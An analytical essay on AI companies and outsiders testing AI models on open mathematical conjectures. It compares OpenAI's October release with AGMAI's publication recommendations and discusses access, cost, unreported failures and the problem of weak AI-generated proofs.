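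Hairer had signed the Fields medallists' declaration, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed by 22 September. It called on AI companies to address the problems it described, so he thought it would be hypocritical to refuse when one of those companies asked for help. He also thought mathematicians couldn't keep complaining about how companies published their results if they wouldn't say how to do it better, and that a refusal would give OpenAI an easy chance to portray mathematicians as "a bunch of out of touch luddites".

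He acknowledged that nine people can't represent a profession with such varied and strong opinions and that companies can ignore their advice. He also expected the companies to spin whatever the group said. In a comment on the post, Jerome Buzzi asked whether advising companies was useful at all. If the companies had cared about academic standards, he wrote, they could easily have hired academics to help meet them. He thought mathematicians should put their energy into organizing themselves.

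### The request to stop

AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. Before giving any advice on publication, the document states that the group does not endorse testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use: "we ask them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models."

The objection applies only to models that outsiders cannot use, so it doesn't cover every test on hard problems. The second round of First Proof, for example, admitted only publicly available models. Capucci (2026) welcomed the advice on Mastodon and noted that AGMAI also thinks companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models.

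AGMAI had received more than 600 replies to a survey that asked how a company should responsibly release its results, with OpenAI's unpublished collection as the example. The group reports that "a clear plurality" supported its recommendations, meaning more people chose them than any alternative, though not necessarily more than half. The replies don't show how many mathematicians want the testing to stop, because the survey asked about releasing results and because people who answer such a survey tend to have stronger opinions than those who don't.

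Some mathematicians disagree with holding back. András Juhász of Oxford, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. He admits that he too fears for his job, but argues that many recent statements confuse such fears with the purpose of mathematical research.

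AGMAI could accept much of this. Its request would delay some solutions until a capable model became public, but anyone could then use that model to look for them. Even so, people would have to wait for any practical uses of a theorem, and the public would learn later how capable the companies' models are.

### The publication rules

AGMAI says that a mathematician who fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it should follow the usual customs of posting a preprint, submitting the paper to a journal and giving talks. The new rules apply to results that the people who prompted the model do not understand. AGMAI thinks the company has to make sure that people come to understand these results.

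Under some of the rules, the company should search the literature and cite whoever first had an idea, even if its model found the idea independently. It should also have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. AGMAI accepts that models may not reach the standard expected of a mathematician, but still expects companies to do their best.

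The papers should go into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with a permanent identifier for each paper and a record of every change. With such a record, Emily Riehl would not have had to rely on memory and an internet archive to work out how OpenAI had changed its Navier–Stokes paper.

For every result, the company should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and an estimate of the cost. It should also formalize the proofs as far as possible. AGMAI suggests adding data that links each part of the written proof to the matching Lean code. This would help readers notice when the two follow different arguments, as they do for Navier–Stokes. If formalization would take too long, the company should publish anyway and state clearly how much it has formalized.

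Another rule is that a company releasing many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and report how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve.

Finally, companies should pay for the work of understanding the results they release, and pay more when those results are important or complicated. AGMAI wants existing nonprofit institutions to distribute the money, so that neither the companies nor AGMAI decides which research to support.

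### How OpenAI's October release compares

OpenAI published its results a week after AGMAI's recommendations, and wrote in its announcement that it had consulted AGMAI and drawn on its advice. The table compares the release with the recommendations, using the announcement, the analysis by Leech and colleagues, and the catalogue Fortnow compiled from the repository.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did | Verdict |
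|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on internal models | Said it was important to continue | Not met |
| Release results as soon as possible | Published 15 days after announcing that it had more than 100 | Met |
| Search the literature and cite earlier ideas | Set up a procedure for citations and promised better ones in future releases | Partly met |
| Write each proof as a conventional paper | Published 722 manuscripts, which Frank Calegari called "atrociously written", and promised better exposition in future | Partly met |
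| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives | Not met |
| Record later changes | Kept a public revision log | Met |
| Don't treat the release as marketing | Presented the results as AI progress and said it was working to release the model | Partly met |
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" | Not met |
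| Publish the prompts for each result | Did so for ten results | Partly met |
| Summarize the model's reasoning for each result | Did so for the same ten | Partly met |
| Give the time and cost for each result | Estimated the computing in ChatGPT Pro time, about three hours on average | Partly met |
| Formalize as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results and promised more | Partly met |
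| List all the results in one document | Published an overview | Met |
| Report failures and explain the choice of problems | Gave the number of problems attempted, about 4,000, but no explanation of the choice in its announcement | Partly met |
| Fund human understanding through existing nonprofits | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow | Partly met |

OpenAI could easily have done better on some of these. Dent reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so the company probably had only a short text to publish for each. It published prompts for fewer than 3% of the results. OpenAI may have withheld the others to keep its methods from competitors, but it could have given that reason.

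Citations and exposition are harder to fix after release. AGMAI had asked companies to improve both beforehand so that mathematicians wouldn't have to. OpenAI has committed to better papers in future releases, and volunteers are now improving the October papers in the oai-math-revised project.

The attempt count was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier announcements, but readers don't know how the company chose the problems, so they can't tell which other problems the success rate applies to.

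### The call to stop working with OpenAI

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) objected to the whole release in a statement on 7 October. It wrote that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and called the publication of over 700 files "a demonstration of power", not of scholarship. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

AHM's main argument is that OpenAI used AGMAI's name while ignoring AGMAI's first request. This criticism is largely fair. In its announcement, OpenAI links to the recommendations and credits them with shaping the release, but never mentions that they begin with a request to stop. A reader who didn't follow the link could easily assume that AGMAI approved of the testing. AHM goes too far when it says OpenAI claimed to derive its legitimacy from AGMAI, since the company claimed only to have consulted the group and used its advice.

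AHM also denied that the release advanced mathematics. That judgement came one day after the release, before anyone could have read most of the papers, and it looks weaker now. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis by building on a method he had recognized in one of the October papers.

A boycott could pressure OpenAI in ways that advice cannot. In May, the company relied on nine outside mathematicians to check the unit-distance disproof and explain why it mattered. Researchers are also among the customers it wants for its scientific tools. But now that models can write their own Lean proofs, OpenAI needs outside mathematicians less for checking. It still needs them to judge which results are important, and boycotters could keep doing this in public without working with the company.

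### OpenAI's reason for continuing

OpenAI responded to the request to stop, though without mentioning it. The company wrote that it wants to give scientists better tools and was working to release the model that had produced the results. It considers it important to keep testing its internal models on mathematics and other sciences because the tests help it develop those tools faster.

A developer needs to know what a model can do before releasing it, and old benchmarks no longer reveal much. But this is a better argument for testing in general than for testing on open problems. OpenAI could instead pay mathematicians for questions they have solved but not yet published, as First Proof does. OpenAI would still be testing the model on new research questions, the mathematicians would keep their priority, and nobody would have to deal with hundreds of unexpected theorems.

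Such a test would be slower and much smaller. First Proof has used only ten questions per round, and experts had to read every answer. Such a test would also miss the most impressive abilities, because solving a problem that someone has already solved doesn't show that a model can do what no person has done. OpenAI could use private tests for most of its development and save open problems for models it is about to release. That would not fully satisfy AGMAI, which objects to any test of advanced problems on models that others can't use, but it would greatly reduce the harms AGMAI describes.

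### The Harvard summit

On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships between universities, companies and government agencies. The participants thought that mathematicians should guide these partnerships and that humans should decide the field's future direction. One of the summit's five working groups covered collaboration between universities and AI companies.

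Much of the report is about credit. Hiring committees have long judged mathematicians mainly by the theorems they were first to prove. The participants want being first to count for less, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little work. They think credit should go to someone who turns a verified AI proof of an important theorem into readable mathematics, and to someone whose independent proof or partial progress overlaps with what a model has produced.

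This would help a young mathematician whose problem appeared among OpenAI's 372 results, because months of work might count for very little under the old custom. The participants also suggest that departments consider accepting research statements that don't mention future plans, which could spare applicants from revealing ideas that someone with a powerful model could pursue first.

The participants did not want a career in mathematics to require AI, and the report recommends keeping opportunities for people who don't use it. The participants also hold authors responsible for their papers even when Lean or an AI model has checked the work. If nobody has specified who did what, the authors should collectively understand the paper in detail.

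Credit helps people justify spending time on AI proofs, but universities still pay their salaries. AGMAI's funding rule would move some of that cost to the companies that produced the proofs. The two proposals complement each other, because money alone won't persuade a young researcher to do work that hiring committees ignore.

### Advising on a practice one opposes

AGMAI asks companies not to use unsolved conjectures as tests of AI models, and it also gives rules for publishing the results if they do. These requests are consistent, just as a doctor can tell a patient to quit smoking and also not to smoke near their children. The danger is that a company follows only the publication rules and claims to be doing what AGMAI asks.

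For the results OpenAI already had in September, AGMAI's approach was the better choice. Refusing to advise would not have undone the proofs. OpenAI might have published them with less information, or kept them private while other people spent years on the same problems. For this reason, AGMAI's principle that companies should release significant results as soon as possible makes sense, even though speed can lead to bad writing and missing citations.

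The case is weaker for results that companies have not yet produced. Once there are accepted rules for publication, a company that follows them can present further testing as responsible. OpenAI may not even have paused. Leech and colleagues discuss a manuscript on the zeta function dated 30 September, the day after AGMAI's request, and one on Hilbert's tenth problem dated 6 October. These may be the dates when OpenAI finished the text rather than when the model found the proofs, but OpenAI was at least still preparing results after the request.

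The rules could also make the practice more attractive. A company that reports its failures, prompts and costs gives the public much better evidence of what its model can do, which makes the model's successes more convincing as advertising. The information is worth this drawback, but AGMAI's rules improve a kind of test that it wants companies to give up.

AGMAI could reduce this risk by publishing its own comparison after each major release, with the request to stop listed first. If a company then cited the group's advice, there would also be a public record of the advice that company had ignored. Preparing the comparison would take nine unpaid people some time, but far less than reading the proofs.

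### What the companies have changed

AGMAI's main request has had no visible effect. OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills construction on 26 October, less than three weeks after the large release. Alpöge used an internal Anthropic model for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he published in November.

AGMAI's division between results that someone understands and results that nobody does is also hard to apply to that proof. Alpöge has promised to explain it, but he had not mastered all of it when he released it, so it falls under the rules for results that nobody fully understands. The Lean code covered the entire argument and so met the rule on formalization, but there was no readable paper.

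The clearest change so far is in how much OpenAI discloses. In August it published "a selection" of ten results without saying how many attempts it had made. By October it had released a large collection, with an approximate count of attempts and a public record of corrections. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had reported failed attempts before AGMAI existed, so OpenAI was partly catching up with its competitors.

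## How public models spread the testing beyond the companies

AGMAI's request to stop covers only models that outsiders cannot use, and such a model can be released within weeks. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra. On 3 September, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers. Soon anyone with a suitable subscription could test the model on any open problem without reporting the results.

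### What an outsider needs

An outsider first needs access to a capable model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Some enterprise customers got it first, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, and OpenAI promised it to ChatGPT subscribers "over the coming days". Commercial timing may not explain the whole delay, since The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI had held the model back earlier in the year because of its hacking ability.

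Users also have a reason to choose open problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's older test with known answers. When scores are that high, a buyer can't learn much from the test about which of two leading models is better at mathematics.

Collections of open problems are free online. Bloom's website has the Erdős problems, and Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures has thousands of statements already written in Lean. In late July Bespoke Labs, an AI company, added ConjectureBench, with 14,865 problems and a link to the source of each. The company describes the work as a two-day sprint, which is about one problem every 12 seconds, so people can hardly have checked that each one is still open or worth solving. Anyone who solves a problem can report the solution on GitHub with the problem's ID, the people and models involved,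 and any checks made.

OpenConjecture is smaller and draws only on recent papers. Its first release contained 890 conjectures from papers posted between 2 February and 17 March 2026. The makers used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate whether each was still open, how interesting it was and how likely someone was to solve it soon. They gave the 20 most promising to GPT-5.4, which produced two claimed proofs and four claimed counterexamples. They had Codex try to translate six of the attempts into Lean, and four compiled. As non-experts, they were reluctant to judge how well the Lean versions matched the original arguments. The people who posed these conjectures may well still be working on them, so disputes like the one over Navier–Stokes could recur on a small scale.

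Outsiders also need money to run these tests. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, lists OpenAI's latest top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, which is a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra cost and the same as Claude Fable 5.2. The table applies the $40 price to two runs by internal models to show what an outsider would pay for the same amount of output. Tokens read would add to both figures.

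| Effort | Cost |
|---|---|
| Cheapest solution to Erdős problem 74 by GPT-6 Astra | $47 |
| One attempt at a conjecture under Epoch AI's rules | Up to $300 |
| The 31 million output tokens Claude used for its August result on the zeta function | About $1,240 |
| One solved conjecture in Epoch AI's benchmark, counting the failed attempts | About $10,000 |
| The 130 billion output tokens OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes | About $5.2 million |

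Problem 74 is a good example of what a small sum can buy. Suppose that for any n points of an infinite network, you can delete a few links and then use just two colours for the points so that no link joins two of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of deleted links grows with n. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours are enough if the number grows sufficiently slowly. Bloom had picked this problem, among others, for Epoch AI, and the cheapest of the model's six solutions took five hours.

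An elaborate set-up may not help much. Epoch AI let its models delegate work to subagents and search an offline library of papers, but neither addition had made a basic agent more accurate in tests on an earlier benchmark of 492 conjectures about integer sequences.

Checking an answer used to require a specialist. Epoch AI has published the Lean statements of its 68 Erdős conjectures and the software that runs the models, and Comparator is also public, so a person with no mathematical training can run the whole test and learn whether the model succeeded. If nobody has yet stated a problem in Lean, someone still has to write the statement and confirm that it expresses the problem correctly.

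### Amateurs and the Erdős problems

Liam Price, a 23-year-old with a ChatGPT Pro subscription, has no advanced training in mathematics, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. In 2026 he gave GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt about an Erdős problem that leading mathematicians had failed to solve. The model produced a solution, which he posted on Bloom's website.

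Scientific American reported that activity on that site had already "skyrocketed" by February, after Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions. Erdős problems suit amateurs because most are self-contained. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told the magazine that solving one doesn't necessarily have broader implications, and a solution to an obscure one is rarely worth sending to a journal. Professionals therefore gain little from such problems, but amateurs may enjoy them and don't need to build a publication record.

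Price's case is the clearest evidence that releasing a model publicly changes who tests it. He did not work for an AI company, could not have used an internal model, and would probably not have attempted the problem by himself.

### Two famous conjectures

People at AI companies used new or public models to settle two much better-known conjectures in the summer of 2026. One was the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. It concerns whether a network of points and links has a collection of cycles that together use every link exactly twice. A cycle is a route along the links that returns to its start without visiting any other point twice.

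Each edge of a cube borders two faces, so the routes around the six faces use every edge twice. The same idea works for any network that can be drawn on paper without crossings, provided it has no bridge, which is a link whose removal would cut off part of the network. No cycle can include a bridge. The conjecture is that every finite network without a bridge has a collection of cycles that uses each link twice, and OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* proves it.

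The model was GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which ran 64 subagents and took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. Thomas Bloom praised the proof but criticized its lack of citations. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI ran the test itself, with a prompt instructing the model not to give up, and timed the announcement to the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

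OpenAI published that prompt in full as *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. It defines every term, including the rule that two parallel links form a cycle of length two, and then asks for a complete resolution. Outsiders who had the model could repeat the experiment and see how often it worked. That is an advantage over the Navier–Stokes run, although later models may have been trained on the proof.

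The other was the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and concerns maps built from polynomials. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) can be undone by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point, and in this example the determinant is 1 everywhere. According to *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, a map can be undone near each point exactly when its determinant is nonzero. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the original everywhere.

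In July, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables. Its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, but the map sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Because the map is explicit, a reader can check the determinant by multiplying out polynomials. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports this check in Isabelle, a rival to Lean. Other people posted Lean checks on the day of the announcement.

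Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable 5 with work that led to the map. The model was public, and Willison gives its price as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. But Smithsonian Magazine identifies Alpöge as a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, so the result is good evidence of what experts can do with a public model but little evidence of what amateurs can do. It also shows that AGMAI's distinction between internal and public models doesn't separate company demonstrations from outside research, since a company's employee can use either kind.

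### After the October release

In October OpenAI wrote that it was "working to responsibly release" the model behind its 372 results. This was the Navier–Stokes model, which Axios reported the company had called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as a new frontier model "for your hardest projects".

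It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is the October model. Willison, who wrote about Astra on its release day, does not connect the two. If they are the same, outsiders got the model 70 days after the Navier–Stokes announcement and 42 days after the October results. If not, they were probably still waiting for the October model in early December, almost three months after the proof.

Users tried GPT-6.2 Astra on open problems within days of its release. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) tested it on problems of finding the cheapest or best option under a set of constraints, such as how to pack bins or schedule jobs. Suppose the best known delivery plan costs $100, and someone has proved that no plan can cost less than $97. The problem stays open until a solver finds a cheaper plan, proves a higher minimum, or does both, so that the two numbers are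 equal.

Rybin took ten open problems from a standard collection and more from other collections. Nine years of work on commercial software had not found or proved the best answers to those ten. One agent worked on each problem for about 30 minutes on average. Rybin reports that the agent outperformed all software designed by people and completely solved all ten problems in one of the groups. The model could search the internet, and in a few cases the best answer was already in the literature.

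According to Rybin, Anthropic had reported similar results on the first collection two weeks earlier, using 300 agents running Claude Fable 5.2. An outsider had now produced a comparable demonstration with one agent per problem. Public access to a better model had nearly erased the company's advantage in scale on problems of this type.

Another group, LuminaBench, solved 15 open problems in three days with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026). The latest five results were three proofs and two refutations. One refuted conjecture gave a formula for the diameter of certain networks, which is the largest number of steps needed to get between any two points. In one case the formula predicted 1,434, but the model proved that the diameter is at most 1,260. It also proved that the formula fails for every n from 28 upwards.

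Lean accepted all five proofs. LuminaBench had Claude Opus 5.5 compare the formal statements with the published conjectures, and used separate Python programs to check particular examples. Few people are available to check the formal statement of an obscure conjecture, so outsiders will be tempted to leave it to a second model. If both models misread the conjecture in the same way, the error could pass every check.

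These problems are much more specialized than those in the best of OpenAI's October results, partly because the company had already tried its own model on about 4,000 problems. If a company runs its internal models on the well-known lists before releasing the models, outsiders start with the problems those models failed to solve, so the outsiders' success rates will look worse.

### How much of AGMAI's complaint release answers

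Once a model is released, AGMAI's objection no longer applies to it. Mathematicians can then use it on their own problems, choose what to publish and take the time to understand it. In Capucci's paraphrase, AGMAI also wants "equitable access" for all mathematicians, and release brings that closer.

But a company that has just released its best model usually has another in training. OpenAI started training the Navier–Stokes model on 28 August, six days before it began to release GPT-6 Astra. By the time most subscribers could use Astra, OpenAI was already running a stronger model on the Millennium problems. To meet AGMAI's request, OpenAI would have had to withhold advanced problems from each new model until outsiders could use it too.

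Equal access also depends on price. Many academics and some amateurs can afford a few hundred dollars for one attempt. At $10,000 per solved conjecture, most mathematicians would need a grant, and hardly any department could pay for another Navier–Stokes run. A mathematician with a subscription therefore can't attempt some problems that a company with 10,000 agents can, even if both use the same model.

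Access schemes, such as OpenAI's free ChatGPT for academic researchers and Google's AI for Math Initiative, reduce this gap for some people, but the companies decide who qualifies and which models to include. A scheme for academics would presumably exclude someone like Price, and free use of a public model doesn't include access to the internal one.

Faster release would also conflict with caution about a model's other abilities. If OpenAI was right to delay GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability, mathematicians could have had the model earlier only with some other safeguard, such as supervised access for a smaller group. That would not meet AGMAI's standard of access for all mathematicians, but it would be better than access for employees only.

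### Whether companies could still stop the testing

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to AGMAI's request, the testing would continue, because outsiders could still use GPT-6.2 Astra, the lists of problems and the checking software. Rybin and LuminaBench needed no help from OpenAI beyond an ordinary account.

Restraint by companies would still affect the hardest problems, because companies can afford far larger runs than almost any customer. It would also give mathematicians more time, because a model's first attempts at hundreds of famous problems would come after release, from many people with different interests. There is good support for the claim that no company can end the practice, but not for the stronger claim that restraint would therefore be pointless.

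A company could set its public models to refuse open problems, but this would be hard to enforce, since a user can present a conjecture as a homework exercise or ask for one lemma at a time. It would also deprive mathematicians of the tools that AGMAI wants them to have.

Models with downloadable weights would remove even this control, because people can run them on their own machines. It is still uncertain whether they can do comparable work. All five models in Epoch AI's Erdős results are closed and come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Four scored zero, so an open-weight model might have to match the newest closed ones to solve anything on that list. Epoch AI's software is public, so anyone with enough computing power could test this.

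### Failures that nobody records

If 68 amateurs had each paid for one of GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts in Epoch AI's benchmark run, two would have announced that they had solved an Erdős problem for less than $250, and the other 66 would probably have said nothing. Readers would have put the price of a solution at about $230, although the group had spent about $10,000 per solution.

The existing projects do little to prevent this. Bespoke Labs asks people to report solutions and improvements to ConjectureBench but doesn't ask for failures. Radar Digital gives LuminaBench's 15 solutions but not the number of problems it tried. OpenConjecture did better by reporting that GPT-5.4 had reached no conclusion on 14 of its 20 problems.

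Reports of failed attempts would help other solvers as well as people who compare models. Epoch AI reports 172 completed attempts by GPT-6 Astra at 56 conjectures, all unsuccessful. A solver who knows this can pick another problem or wait for a better model, rather than risk paying $300 to repeat an experiment that has already failed several times.

Lists such as ConjectureBench could accept short reports of failed attempts, including the model, prompt and cost. But people have little reason to write these reports, and a list that relies on volunteers would never be complete. The companies that sell the models could probably estimate the number of failed attempts from their usage logs. After the Navier–Stokes dispute, however, many mathematicians would not want a company to search their conversations for open problems, even just to count the attempts.

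### Weak proofs

The easiest way to test a model on an open problem is to ask for a proof in ordinary prose and send the result to someone else. Lauren Williams of Harvard is one of the organizers of First Proof. In February 2026, within days of its launch, people had filled her inbox and social media pages with claimed solutions. She told Scientific American that a model will produce a solution "90 percent of the time" and will sound confident about it. Many entrants couldn't tell whether their own answers were right, so the organizers had to check them.

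Journals had the same trouble by June. The journalist Siobhan Roberts, quoted in Simanaitis (2026), reported that editors were complaining about a flood of plausible AI-generated papers and proofs with errors that mathematicians found hard to spot. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits what happened at First Proof.

Neither account includes counts from before and after a model's release, so the idea that each new public model increases the number of weak proofs is a forecast. Better models could raise or lower the number. They make fewer mistakes per proof, but they attract more users, and their remaining mistakes may be subtler.

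AGMAI wrote its publication rules for AI companies, so they don't cover this problem. The group can ask OpenAI to pay for the work of understanding 372 results, but a 23-year-old with a subscription can't fund a workshop. The older rule, that authors should understand their papers and take full responsibility for them, would exclude many amateurs, including some whose models have found correct proofs.

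Editors and the owners of problem sites could instead refuse to read an AI proof unless it comes with a Lean version and a specialist has checked the statement. This would shift most of the work of checking to the person who ran the model. It would also shut out some correct and important work, at least for a while. For example, few amateurs would have had the resources to produce the 1.2-million-line Lean version of the unit-distance disproof.
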